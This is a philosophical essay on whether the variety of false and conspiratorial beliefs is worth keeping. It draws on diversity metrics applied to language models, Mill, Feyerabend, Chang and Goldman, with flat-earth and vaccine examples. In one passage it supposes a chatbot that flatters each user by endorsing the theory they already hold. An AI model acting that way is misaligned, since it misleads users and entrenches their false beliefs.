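# Whether the diversity of false and conspiratorial beliefs is worth preserving

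## What a diversity score counts, and why false beliefs are a problem for it

Epistemic diversity is the variety of claims about the world that a population holds or that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces. Researchers have begun to measure it because many people now take their questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a few such systems give everyone the same few answers, they could narrow what a whole society knows. The usual measures come from ecology, where biologists use them to express the variety of species in a habitat as a single number. Applied to beliefs, that number drops as more people come to think alike, whether because a small culture's account of its own past dies out or because people stop believing that NASA staged the moon landings. Most people would call the first change a loss, but philosophers have given conflicting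 answers about whether the second is one too.

### One crash and five explanations

Suppose 1,000 people have views on why an airliner crashed. Investigators correctly blame a mechanical failure, and 600 people accept that account. The other 400 split evenly among four false conspiracy theories, such as a missile test that the air force covered up or an insurance plot by the airline.

The standard way to score this mix is Hill–Shannon diversity. Write p for the share of people who hold a given belief, and add up over all the beliefs:

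D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The sum with its minus sign is the Shannon entropy of the mix. Its exponential, D, is the number of equally common beliefs that would be as diverse as the observed mix. In the crash example, the accurate account contributes 0.306 to the entropy and each conspiracy theory contributes 0.230. The total is 1.228, which makes D 3.41.

Now a public inquiry persuades 300 of the 400 doubters. Nine hundred people hold the accurate account, 25 hold each conspiracy theory, and D falls to 1.59. By this measure the population has lost more than half of its diversity. Suppose instead that the inquiry goes badly and 900 people come to believe the missile theory, while 25 hold the accurate account and 25 hold each of the three remaining theories. The shares are again 90% and four times 2.5%, so D is again 1.59. Theemphasis on shares alone means that D cannot show whether most people have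 learned why the plane came down or have come to believe a false theory.

The reason is that the formula uses only how common each belief is, not what the belief says. *Estimating Mean Rarity*, a guide to software for computing such scores, defines the rarity of a type as one divided by its share of the population, and D is the geometric mean of rarity across everyone in the population. Before the inquiry, a person with the accurate view has a rarity of 1.67 and a conspiracy theorist has a rarity of 10.

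Picking another score from the same family does not help either. D is one of the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. A plain count of beliefs gives rare ones the most weight, while the reciprocal of the sum of squared shares gives them very little. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) stress that the researcher has to choose that weight.

| Population | People who hold the accurate account | Count of beliefs | Hill–Shannon diversity | Reciprocal of summed squares |
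|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inquiry | 600 | 5 | 3.41 | 2.50 |
| The inquiry persuades | 900 | 5 | 1.59 | 1.23 |
| The missile theory wins | 25 | 5 | 1.59 | 1.23 |
| All five beliefs equally common | 200 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last row is the most awkward for anyone who would treat the score as a target. With five beliefs, D reaches its maximum when 800 of the 1,000 people are wrong. Getting there from the starting point would require persuading 400 people to give up a true belief.

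This is not a fault in the mathematics, since ecologists count species, which cannot be true or false. In *Entropy and Diversity*, Leinster notes that diversity measures have traditionally reflected only how abundant each species is, then develops measures that can also include similarities between species or the value someone places on each. Measures of belief diversity could be adapted in similar ways. Even in ecology, the plain scores depend on judgements about what matters. Newman and Peres-Neto describe a conservation biologist who can protect only one of two communities, one with more species and the other with fewer species in more even numbers. Which community counts as more diverse depends on how much weight the biologist gives to rare species, which the data cannot determine. Measuring the diversity of beliefs also requires deciding whether truth should count at all.

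### Conspiracy theories, misinformation and pseudoscience

The four conspiracy theories in the crash example were assumed to be false, but we can't assume that about real ones. From here on, a conspiracy theory is an explanation of an event by a secret plot of two or more actors, whether or not the explanation is true. Most philosophers who write on the subject prefer a neutral definition of this sort, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*. Oddly, this definition includes the official account of the 9/11 attacks, since it describes a plot by al-Qaeda, and the correct explanation of a surprise party.

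Other definitions avoid these results but create other problems. The philosopher David Coady reserves the term for explanations that oppose the official one at a given time. Wikipedia in 2019 confined it to cases in which other explanations are more probable. *Genuine Generalism* proposes that, in the ordinary sense of the term, a conspiracy theory is undermined by the testimony of people who are better placed to know. That may well be closer to what people mean when they say "it's just a conspiracy theory". But a definition with a defect built in would decide too much of the question of diversity in advance. For example, a rule that excluded every secret plot from the count would have excluded the right explanation of Watergate along with the wrong explanations of many other scandals.

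Misinformation is a simpler notion that covers false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The missile theory of the crash is misinformation even if everyone who repeats it believes it. A true conspiracy theory is not misinformation if it is told accurately.

Pseudoscience is doctrine that is presented as science but does not meet science's standards of evidence. In *Science and Pseudo-Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008, revised 2025), Sven Ove Hansson says that the word is value-laden and that defining it neutrally would miss the point. He also distinguishes pseudoscience from ordinary error. A biochemist who botches one experiment has done bad science. If she runs one sloppy experiment after another and always interprets them as support for the same rejected claim, she has moved into pseudoscience, because her work now serves a deviant doctrine.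 A correct description of the structure of DNA is not pseudoscientific, even if it appears in a creationist book.

Hansson compares a palaeontologist who wrongly assigns a dinosaur's thigh bone to a mammal with a creationist who believes that humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The palaeontologist will listen to colleagues and will probably give way if their arguments are strong, whereas the creationist has a stock of ways to evade counterarguments. A diversity score counts both errors the same way, by how many people hold them, although the first is likely to disappear in the normal course of research and the second may last for generations.

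### Two metrics, with and without a test of truth

Two groups have applied epistemic diversity to language models, and they treat falsehood in nearly opposite ways. Wright and colleagues (first released in 2025, revised in 2026) used Hill–Shannon diversity and counted every claim. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall, the 9/11 attacks and misinformation, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. The models answered each prompt twice, once from their training alone and once with retrieved web pages. A language model split the resulting 1.7 million responses into about 70 million short statements.

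Wright and colleagues next grouped statements that make the same claim. For each new statement, a program retrieved the six most similar earlier ones and grouped it with one of them only if each statement entailed the other. They had good reason to be this strict, because a method that used similarity alone would tend to group an assertion with its denial. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with a "not" in it score 0.94 for similarity on a common text-comparison model. Requiring mutual entailment puts them in separate groups. Finally, they cut the samples down to equal completeness, as Roswell and colleagues recommend, and computed D from the sizes of the groups.

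The method's strictness makes it precise but also lets errors raise the score. If a model affirms a fact in most of its answers and denies it in a few, the denials form a new group and D goes up. The instructions for splitting responses required statements to be faithful to the response, but no step of the main measurement checked whether they were true. The closest thing to such a check was in a side analysis of whose knowledge the models reproduce, where the researchers kept only claims that matched a Wikipedia page in English or in a local language. They did this to compare languages, and the main scores do not use that filter.

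Diversity rose over successive generations in three of the four model families; the exception was Alibaba's Qwen. Still, every model scored below a simple baseline built from up to 40 Google results per topic. The most diverse model, GPT-5 of August 2025, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results. Wright and colleagues take this gap as a warning that people who replace search with chatbots will see a narrower range of information. That is plausible, but the scores don't measure how much of the web's extra variety is accurate. Some of the gap could be local detail that the models omit, and some could be errors they have learned not to repeat. The paper mentions factuality only in its limitations, as something to consider alongside diversity.

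Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model makes available, so false answers don't count. To measure it, they first settle what would make an answer to a given question valid and whether the valid answers can be listed. They then assemble a stand-in for the full set of valid answers, such as a reference list or a catalogue of known proofs, sample the model's output, and calculate how much of that set the output covers. Coverage is narrow when the number of valid answers that appear falls below a threshold the evaluator chooses to suit the task.

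In one test, researchers asked ten models for short texts about well-known people in six professions and compared the names with Wikipedia's lists. Together, the models covered from 2% of the listed names (for composers) to 24% (for women philosophers). All 100 of Llama 4's short articles on a physicist were about Stephen Hawking. The researchers used GPT-4o, another language model, to check whether names missing from Wikipedia belonged to real people who were well known in the profession. This check was meant to catch answers such as Aristotle, whom one model quoted as a well-known woman philosopher. A measure that counted every claim would have counted that answer toward diversity.

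A validity filter, a rule that removes claims judged false or indefensible before anyone computes diversity, does make a difference, but someone still has to judge which claims are valid. Kirsten and colleagues take no position on how to do this and assume that someone outside the system can. That assumption is harmless for a list of chemists, but when 40% of the public rejects the official finding on a plane crash, most of the dispute is about who should judge. The group also did not fully apply the filter in its second test. They asked for proofs of nine mathematical problems, then told GPT-5 to sort the proofs by strategy and disregard whether each was correct. A flawed proof by induction could therefore count towards the range of "valid" strategies, as long as it was not left unfinished.

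Kirsten and colleagues did not design their coverage measure for a case like the 1,000 people, but it can be applied there. The crash has one valid explanation, and somebody holds it before the inquiry, so coverage is already complete. It is still complete after the inquiry persuades 300 doubters, so the correction no longer looks like a loss, which seems right. But coverage is also complete when the missile theory has won and only 25 people know the truth, because the measure records whether anyone holds a valid answer, not how many people do. Kirsten and colleagues separately report how heavily a model's answers concentrate on a few names, and a population would need a similar second figure.

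Filtering out false claims is also in tension with Kirsten and colleagues' motivation. They appeal to the philosopher Kevin Zollman's argument for transient diversity, a variety of opinion that lasts long enough for a community to test its options and then gives way to agreement. During that period some of the competing theories are wrong, and nobody yet knows which. A perfect filter would remove the wrong theories before the community had tested them, though Zollman wants them preserved until then. If the filter waited for the evidence, it would have to let some false claims through.

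### What a system says and what people believe

Both metrics measure the diversity of AI output, which can be higher or lower than the diversity of what people believe. An AI system might give the mechanical account to all 1,000 people and fail to persuade 400 of them, so that its output has a diversity of 1 while the population still scores 3.41. If it instead gave every user all five explanations, with the evidence against four of them, its varied output might lead nearly everyone to the same belief. A system that flattered each user by endorsing the theory they already held would show high diversity across conversations, even though no user encountered a second view.

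Asserting a theory is also different from reporting it. "Some people think that a missile hit the plane" is true, even in a reply that goes on to refute the missile theory. A developer can therefore keep information about false beliefs available without wanting anyone to adopt them. The way the system offers that information also matters. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for another person turn after turn, ten responses contained 8.2 different valid names on average, compared with 2.9 in ten separate runs of the same prompt. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether conversations with AI systems change people's beliefs, and in which direction.

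### Three things that "preserve" can mean

Preserving a false belief may only mean not punishing people who hold it. It may also mean not trying to argue them out of it, or actively keeping the belief alive, for instance by teaching it, funding its advocates or designing a chatbot to promote it whenever it loses followers. In the crash example, the score can fall from 3.41 to 1.59 even if the country punishes nobody, because the inquiry may persuade people by evidence alone. Keeping the score at 3.41 against good evidence would probably take deliberate effort.

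Arguments for one of these policies often fail to support the others. In 2009 proposals summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule considered four government responses to false and harmful conspiracy theories: banning them, taxing their spread, answering them publicly, and sending people into the groups that produce them to introduce other views. They rejected bans and taxes but not attempts to correct the theories. They described covert participation as a way of adding cognitive diversity, which it might do inside a closed group while reducing the variety of belief in the country as a whole. Coady objected that they took the government's good intentions for granted, and that discovery of the scheme would confirm conspiracy theorists' suspicions. His objection applies to secret persuasion by the state, but not to a newspaper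 that prints the investigators' findings.

The philosopher Juha Räikkä comes closer to the active sense. He thinks it is important that every country has some people interested in investigative journalism and political conspiracy theorising, partly because their investigations make governments more careful. He wants to keep a practice of suspicion, which could flourish even if every false theory about the crash died out.

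There are four competing views on whether the loss of false beliefs matters. The first is that false beliefs are worth keeping, because people who never meet opposition come to hold even true beliefs poorly and may miss errors in what they believe. The second values variety only for its help in finding the truth, so it holds that nothing of worth is lost when everyone converges on the right answer. The third is that dissent is valuable while a question is open, but not once the evidence leaves no reasonable room for rival views. The fourth would protect disagreement about how to live and what to value, but let disagreement about settled facts disappear.

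## The case for keeping false beliefs: Mill and Feyerabend

People who think false beliefs are worth keeping usually appeal to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) argued that neither a government nor a hostile public should silence an opinion, even if only one person holds it. His second chapter gives four reasons. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth. If it is wholly false, people who never have to defend the truth against it will come to hold the truth as a prejudice, and in time they may forget what the truth means. The last two reasons matter most here because they apply even when everyone knows the opinion is false.

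Two beliefs can test the case for keeping false beliefs. One is that the Earth is flat. Daniel Munro describes flat-earthers who say they are trusting their own eyes and accuse the scientific establishment of covering up what anyone can see. The other is that vaccines cause autism and that health officials know it and hide it. Neil Levy gives "vaccines cause autism" as an example of a bad belief, meaning one that contradicts settled expert opinion. Flat-earthers rarely hurt anyone, but people who believe the vaccine theory may leave their children unprotected against measles.

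### Opinions that might be true, or partly true

Mill's argument from fallibility begins with the observation that everyone admits to making mistakes, but few people take precautions against being wrong about any particular opinion. They trust their church, class or country instead, although a man who is an Anglican because he was born in London would have been a Buddhist if he had been born in Peking. Mill concludes that when we refuse to hear an opinion because we are sure it is false, we treat our own certainty as absolute certainty.

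Mill himself raises the obvious objection that governments levy taxes and wage wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be able to ban errors that they sincerely believe to be dangerous. He answers that we may presume an opinion true, and act on it, because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, but not in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. Even Newton's physics, he says, would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

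This protects the chance to object but doesn't require anyone to keep objecting. Mill says that our best-supported beliefs rest on a "standing invitation" to the whole world to prove them unfounded, and he allows that nobody may accept it. All 1,000 people in the crash example could come to believe the investigators and still meet his condition, as long as anyone could reopen the case.

The vaccine theory is a harder case, because most parents can't assess the medical evidence for themselves. Levy thinks non-experts in that position should defer to experts. For the sake of argument, Mill grants a similar proposal, that ordinary people might trust specialists to deal with objections. But he asks how anyone could know that the specialists' answers were satisfactory if the objectors had no chance to show otherwise. If officials suppressed even worthless objections, a parent who couldn't tell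 them from serious ones wouldn't know whether the experts agreed because of the evidence or because of the ban. This is probably the best argument in the chapter for leaving vaccine sceptics free to speak, but it would work just as well if the sceptics spoke, lost the argument and changed their minds.

Mill thinks the most common kind of disagreement is one in which each side has part of the truth. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated Europeans admired it. According to Mill, Rousseau's views contained more error than theirs, but also truths they had missed about the worth of a simple life and the hypocrisies of polite society. On great open questions, such as how to balance property against equality, Mill would not just tolerate but encourage whichever side was in the minority.

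Mill makes this claim about "subjects not palpable to sense", so it gives little support to the flat-earther, whose theory seems to contain no neglected truth. A builder can treat a small site as flat, but engineers already know that, and they know when the approximation fails. The vaccine theory contains more truth, since vaccines do have rare side effects and manufacturers do have a financial interest in playing them down. If a health authority never mentioned either fact, Mill would expect angry, one-sided people to point it out, and he would be glad they did. Once the authority published the figures, however, nobody would need to believe in a plot for that part of the truth to be known. Mill similarly compares Rousseau's influence to a flood that subsides and leaves a useful deposit behind.

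### Why true beliefs might need opponents

Mill thinks that we lose something without an opinion even if it is entirely false. People who never hear a true belief contested come to hold it as "dead dogma". They can't say why they believe it, and they may drop it at the first plausible argument against it. Even if they never meet such an argument, Mill denies that they know the truth in the way a rational being should: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

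Mill makes an exception for mathematics. A student who follows the proof of a theorem in geometry understands why it is true without ever meeting anyone who denies it, because all the argument is on one side. In the natural sciences, some other explanation of the same facts is always possible. For example, the Sun might circle the Earth, or burning things might release phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in. To understand why the oxygen theory is right, a person has to know why the phlogiston theory is wrong. In morals, religion and politics, Mill estimates that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion is explaining away whatever seems to favour a different one.

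By this test the shape of the Earth belongs with phlogiston, since the ground looks flat. In *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, Veber (2021) uses flat-earth theory to ask whether universities have good epistemic reasons (reasons to do with knowledge) to keep speakers off campus. He quotes a flat-earth manifesto on the lighthouse at Dunkirk. The light is 194 feet high and sailors can see it from 28 miles away, but according to the manifesto, it would be 190 feet below the horizon if the Earth were a globe. Most of us know that the conclusion is false, but probably few of us could find the mistake.

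One thing missing from the argument is the height of the observer. By the manifesto's own rule of thumb, the Earth's surface drops by 8 inches times the square of the distance in miles. A light at 194 feet therefore reaches the horizon after about 17 miles. A sailor 80 feet above the water, perhaps up a mast, has a horizon about 11 miles away. The two distances add up to 28 miles, so the light would be just visible on a globe, even without an atmosphere. In practice the air usually bends light slightly around the curve, so a lower mast would do. (The manifesto also puts Dunkirk in southern France.)

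Veber thinks that this kind of work brings understanding, which he distinguishes from memorising facts. It also makes a true belief more stable. A traveller who has seen a map will keep going when the road loops backwards for a while, but one who guessed the right road may turn around. Flat-earthers also have harder arguments than the one about the lighthouse. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher of science who attended their 2018 conference in Denver, found some of the puzzles hard because they were so "intricately wrong".

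Mill thought that students must hear objections from people who believe them, defend them in earnest and do their utmost for them. When a teacher presents an objection, he presents its refutation too, and the student never feels the objection's force. Yet in the same paragraph Mill says that if an important truth has no opponents, we must imagine some and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could devise. Veber agrees that students benefit from facing a committed opponent but thinks that a good actor could play the part. His example is the philosopher William Lycan, who rejects dualism, the view that mind and body are separate substances. Lycan once spent a whole semester pretending to be a dualist and defending the view as energetically as he could. The exercise advanced his own thinking and led to new research. If Veber is right, students can have a formidable opponent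 without anyone holding a false belief.

Mill expects free discussion to benefit the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", not committed partisans, whom he admits it often hardens. This can justify debates with conspiracy theorists, because an audience might learn something from an exchange with a man who dismisses every photograph from space as a fake. But it also makes deliberately preserving his belief harder to defend, because he would have to stay wrong so that other people could understand the truth better. Believing in a flat earth does him little harm, but in the vaccine case some of the harm falls on the believer's children and on neighbours' babies who are too young for the vaccine.

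Veber chose the example of the flat-earther partly because it has so little moral or practical importance. He extends his conclusion to other "stupid ideas", but it still concerns epistemic reasons, so it leaves open whether the risk of disease is a good reason to act differently. Nash, in a Durham University thesis, complains that philosophers of science have concentrated on what dissent does for knowledge and largely neglected its other effects on non-experts and society.

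Mill's argument about lost meaning is harder to apply to conspiracy theories. His main example is Christianity. Believers repeat that the poor are blessed and that a person whose cloak is taken should give up his coat too, but in Mill's estimate not one in a thousand guides his conduct by such sayings. The early Christians, who had to defend their faith against enemies, took it far more seriously. Plain facts probably don't lose their meaning in the same way. Pilots and navigators rely on the roundness of the Earth every day, whether or not anybody denies it.

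"Vaccines prevent measles" might be closer to what Mill had in mind, since it may mean very little to a parent who has never seen a case. But that is because she lacks experience of the disease. Mill says that people grasp the full meaning of many truths only through experience, though he adds that hearing them argued over would have helped. Nobody proposes letting measles spread to teach parents what it is like, and it isn't obvious why we should preserve the false theory about vaccines for that purpose.

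### The "gradual narrowing" of opinion

Mill argues that truths go stale without opponents. He then asks whether part of mankind must therefore persist in error so that the rest can appreciate the truth, and whether a truth dies as soon as everyone accepts it. He replies, "I affirm no such thing." As people improve, he says, the number of doctrines that nobody disputes will constantly grow, and human well-being can almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that have reached that point. He calls this "gradual narrowing of the bounds of diversity of opinion" both inevitable and indispensable.

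Mill argues that when the last opponents of a truth disappear, everyone else loses an important aid to understanding it, because they no longer have to explain or defend it. He judges that this loss doesn't outweigh the benefit of universal agreement, but he calls the loss "no trifling drawback".

Mill's reasoning separates the two outcomes of the airliner inquiry that had the same diversity score. If the inquiry persuades the doubters, he would call that progress, though with a drawback. If the missile theory wins, he would not, since he calls the consolidation of erroneous opinions "dangerous and noxious". The drawback in the first outcome would depend on whether the 900 people who accept the investigators' account still face a serious challenge to it, so it would not be proportional to the fall in the score. Twenty-five articulate doubters might provide that challenge better than 400 who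 keep their suspicions to themselves.

Mill also thinks that teaching could substitute for real opponents. He asks teachers for a "contrivance" that would make the difficulties of a question as vivid to the learner as if an opponent were pressing them and trying to convert him. One of his two historical models is Socrates, who questioned people until they realised that they didn't understand the opinions they had picked up. The other is the disputations of medieval schools, in which pupils had to defend their own view and refute the opposite one, although they took their premises from authority. Mill complains that the education of his own day has nothing comparable, and that someone who learns only from teachers and books doesn't have to hear both sides.

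Mill wants us to thank real dissenters where they exist, since they do for us what we would otherwise have to do ourselves with much more work. But he doesn't propose keeping them in error. He opposes punishing people for a false belief, but he never asks anyone to stop arguing with them. He thinks we can rely on human judgement only because discussion and experience can correct its mistakes. To keep a dying belief alive, he suggests only that we imagine its defenders.

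*Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* interprets the chapter similarly. It takes Mill to be defending discussion primarily for the sake of knowledge, in a broad sense, and finds a wider, though still limited, defence of free speech in his next chapter. If this is correct, anyone who values variety of opinion for its own sake will need a reason from outside Mill's chapter on discussion.

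Some recent worries about chatbots resemble Mill's. Slater (2025) argues in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* that a language model can do harm even if it accurately repeats what it learned in training. It might make opinion more uniform, weaken challenges to orthodox views (true or false) and entrench false beliefs. He recalls that Google's AI-written search summary once passed on advice from the satirical website *The Onion* to eat at least one small rock a day. Few people would believe that, but a model could just as accurately repeat a mistake that most experts accept, and Mill's argument from fallibility applies directly to such a case.

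When the orthodox view is true, the harm would be the drawback that Mill described, and his remedy might be easier to provide now than in 1859. A chatbot could play the flat-earther for a student who wanted to practise, much as Lycan played the dualist. But the student would have to ask for this, and a chatbot that only answers the question it is asked has the fault that Mill found in books. The exercise might also persuade some students that the false view is true, and experiments could test this.

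### Feyerabend's stronger claim

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science, went further than Mill. He thought that even a well-confirmed theory needs rivals, because scientists may never notice some of the evidence against it without another theory to work with. In *Against Method* (1975) he advised them to invent and develop theories that contradict the accepted view, even when that view is well confirmed. He called this the principle of proliferation.

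Chang (2024), in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, finds the argument in letters Feyerabend wrote to Thomas Kuhn around 1961. Kuhn held that a mature science progresses when everyone in a field works within a single framework, or paradigm. He wasn't worried that this would trap them in error, because detailed work within a paradigm eventually produces results the paradigm can't explain. Feyerabend replied that such work reveals only certain kinds of problems.

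Feyerabend's example was Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. He claimed that physicists who had only an established theory of heat that made no reference to atoms would not have discovered that the jittering was a problem for it. In the rival kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules. Physicists used this theory to predict how particles should move if molecules were constantly striking them, and they could test the prediction by experiment. An observation is of little use against a theory until someone sees that it is relevant and knows what to measure, and physicists learned both from the rival theory. Chang says that historians could dispute the details but finds the general point plausible.

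The kinetic theory, however, was broadly right. To defend false beliefs in the same way, we would need to show that false rivals also lead people to useful evidence. They surely can, since a wrong theory may prompt an experiment that nobody would otherwise have run. But at this stage Feyerabend's argument covered only theories that were "factually adequate", and he ruled out ad hoc excuses and any manoeuvre that made a theory harder to test. Flat-earth theory fails the first condition because it doesn't fit the known facts. The vaccine theory fails the second whenever its defenders dismiss each study that finds no link with autism as part of the cover-up.

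By the time he wrote *Against Method*, Feyerabend was far more permissive. Lloyd (1996), in *The Anachronistic Anarchist*, quotes his advice that scientists should try to improve theories that have lost the competition rather than discard them, which is sometimes called tenacity. He claimed that no idea is too ancient or absurd to improve our knowledge, and he was willing to take ideas from religion, myth and even "the ramblings of madmen". His favourite example was Galileo, who he said broke the accepted rules of method by letting refuted theories support one another in defence of the Copernican system.

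Feyerabend also rejected the idea that knowledge gradually approaches the truth. He pictured it as an "ever increasing ocean of mutually incompatible" alternatives, each of which forces the others to become more precise. Mill saw the narrowing of opinion as a sign of progress that had a drawback, but Feyerabend did not consider it progress. He therefore comes much closer than Mill to saying that the world is worse off when a refuted theory disappears.

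For Feyerabend, keeping a copy of a refuted theory in a library would not have been enough, because a theory leads to new tests only if somebody develops it. Lloyd explains that Feyerabend wanted scientists to treat theories as descriptions of reality, and not merely as tools for prediction, because they would then develop them as far as they could. A few stubborn researchers could do that, and it is hard to see what is gained if hundreds of other people also accept the missile theory without adding anything to it. A count of the theories under development would therefore measure what Feyerabend valued better than Hill–Shannon diversity does. In the crash example, that count is five both before and after the inquiry, even though 300 people changed their minds.

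Kidd, in *Feyerabend, Science and Scientism*, says that some of the charges that Feyerabend was a friend of pseudoscience are easy to rebut. Lloyd (1997), in *Feyerabend, Mill, and Pluralism*, suggests that many of Feyerabend's odder positions were attempts to play the "defender of unpopular minority opinion", a part that Mill thought necessary. If so, Feyerabend had something in common with Lycan in his seminar. At least once, though, Feyerabend approved of a state that actively preserved a tradition. Chang recounts that he admired the Communist government of China for restoring traditional medicine to equality with Western medicine.

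### A more moderate pluralism

Chang tries to keep the benefits of Feyerabend's pluralism while leaving room for the concentrated work that Kuhn admired. He distinguishes two forms of pluralism. Tolerant pluralism allows several "systems of practice" in the same field, so that everyone can benefit from what each does well. In interactive pluralism, which he prefers, the systems also compete, borrow from one another and sometimes combine. The wave and particle theories of light each produced much knowledge before quantum mechanics replaced them both. Special relativity grew out of the tension between Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Newton's mechanics, and astronomers still used Newton's mechanics afterwards to calculate the movements of planets.

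Under tolerant pluralism, the members of a system may be as dogmatic as they like, provided they don't suppress anyone else. But tolerance doesn't entitle every system to equal support. Chang says resources still have to be distributed, and he leaves this to the imperfect methods by which democracies settle competing claims. He also takes a milder view of the madmen, and suggests we might borrow an idea from them to improve our own system without taking up their way of thinking and living.

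Chang's pluralism suggests judging a belief by what its adherents can do with it. Flat-earthers have not produced better maps or navigated more reliably. People who believe the vaccine theory sometimes collect reports of illness after vaccination, and a few of those reports may deserve investigation, but doctors can follow them up without believing in a plot. Interaction also requires each side to regard the other as worth dealing with, and someone who thinks that every vaccine researcher is lying has already ruled that out. So this approach gives us little reason to preserve either belief, though it would protect people who wanted to work on one of them at their own expense.

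### Did Feyerabend read Mill correctly?

Feyerabend believed that he was following Mill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he claimed in 1970 to be applying the liberalism of *On Liberty* to scientific method, and in 1978 he wrote that nobody could improve on Mill's arguments. Lloyd accepts the connection and recommends reading Feyerabend in light of Mill's principles. *Logic, Liberty, and Anarchy*, by Staley, also defends the connection. It argues that *On Liberty* is compatible with *A System of Logic*, Mill's treatise on the rules of scientific reasoning, although such rules might seem to conflict with the openness of *On Liberty*.

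The opposing view is that Mill left science out of the argument altogether. On this reading, he mentions Newton and other scientific examples only to contrast them with morals, religion and politics, and his other writings show that he regarded Newton's laws as genuine discoveries.

*On Liberty* supports both readings. Mill says that people should be free to question Newton, and his phlogiston example implies that people understand even a scientific truth poorly if they have never seen the alternative ruled out. But he also complains that too few people learn to criticise arguments, and says that this causes a shortage of great thinkers everywhere except in "the mathematical and physical departments of speculation". On any other subject, he continues, people's opinions count as knowledge only if they have done the mental work that arguing with opponents would have required.

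These remarks don't fit together perfectly. The likeliest interpretation is that Mill wanted science to stay open to challenge but did not think scientists needed living opponents in the way that moralists and politicians do. On this reading, he saw the least need for opponents on matters of physical or medical fact, which are what flat-earthers and vaccine sceptics are mistaken about.

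## The case that convergence on the truth loses nothing

Mill thought that people lose something when everyone agrees on a truth, though he considered the loss worth accepting. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that we should judge practices of inquiry by how much true belief they produce, a view he called veritism and defended at length in *Knowledge in a Social World*. By that standard, people lose nothing by agreeing unless they end up with fewer true beliefs, and variety of opinion matters only as a means to true belief. If variety helps people find out why a plane crashed, they should protect it, but once everyone knows the answer, they lose nothing when the other answers disappear.

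### What a veritist counts

Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, wants to increase "truth-possession", which roughly means believing truths, rather than agreement. He grants that consensus keeps the peace, but says that a consensus on a flat Earth would be "not a notable intellectual achievement". Truth-possession comes in degrees, so a woman who raises her confidence in a true claim from 0.40 to 0.80 has gained some. The same change is a loss if the claim is false. Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, ranks suspended judgement below true belief and above false belief.

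By this standard, one of the two airliner inquiry outcomes with the same diversity score is a gain and the other is a heavy loss. Even an inquiry that left 300 conspiracy theorists unsure what to think would count as a modest improvement.

Goldman also gives a reason to expect that people who learn will converge. He and Moshe Shaked proved that someone who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, will on average move towards the truth. Suppose an investigator gives the mechanical account a probability of 0.40 and sends a broken bolt to a laboratory. The test finds metal fatigue 90% of the time if a mechanical failure caused the crash, and 30% of the time if something else did. The mechanical account is true, so she has a 90% chance of a positive result, which raises her confidence to 0.67, and a 10% chance of a negative one, which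 lowers it to 0.09. Her expected confidence therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.61.

The proof requires her to know how reliable the test is, which Goldman admits is hard in practice. It also requires a starting probability other than 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to a man who has completely ruled out the mechanical account. But the evidence can be other people's testimony, such as the inquiry's report. If all 1,000 people weighed the report this way, most would move towards the same account, and diversity would fall because they had learned something.

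Before that point, a veritist may want much variety. Goldman's best example is forensic science. A court district typically relies on one laboratory, whose staff know that prosecutors like to hear that a sample matches the defendant. The economist Roger Koppl argued that competition would check this bias. In an experimental game that mimicked the situation, he and his colleagues found that three competing sources of reports cut the error rate by two-thirds compared with one. Goldman adds that the laboratories may have to stay ignorant of one another's results so that they can't collude. The different reports are valuable because they help the jury, so nobody would want a laboratory to stand by a mistaken match after its rivals had exposed it.

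The claim that nothing is lost covers only what Goldman calls intellectual value, which he says other values can sometimes outweigh. He accepts that ignorance is often better than knowledge, as when strangers don't know your bank PIN. A veritist can therefore admit that a man who gives up flat-earth theory may lose his friends at the conference in Denver. Preserving the theory to protect those friendships would require a separate argument about the value of friendship.

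### Does truth win in open competition?

Someone could accept all this and still want to leave every false belief in circulation, because they think truth wins when ideas compete freely. The US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave this "marketplace of ideas" argument its best-known form in 1919, when he wrote that the best test of a thought's truth is whether it can win acceptance in the market. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox (1996) took the comparison with markets literally and concluded that economic theory does not support it.

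Part of the trouble is that competitive markets supply what buyers will pay for, which includes truth only if buyers want it and can recognise it. Someone who buys a kettle soon discovers whether it boils water, but Goldman and Cox point out that people who pay for information don't know in advance what they will hear, and may be unable to tell whether it is true even afterwards. Economists have shown that sellers sometimes have to reveal the quality of their goods, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. This holds only if buyers can verify what sellers disclose and sellers are penalised for lying, and a man selling videos about the missile may face neither verification nor a penalty. Goldman and Cox also cite research suggesting that, even in physics, correction notices in journals do little to stop a published mistake from spreading.

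In *Facts and the First Amendment*, Schauer makes a similar complaint about the American free-speech tradition. He observes that falsehoods thrive in a country with very wide freedom of speech. His examples include the theories that President Bush knew about the September 11 attacks beforehand and that doctors and drug companies created AIDS.

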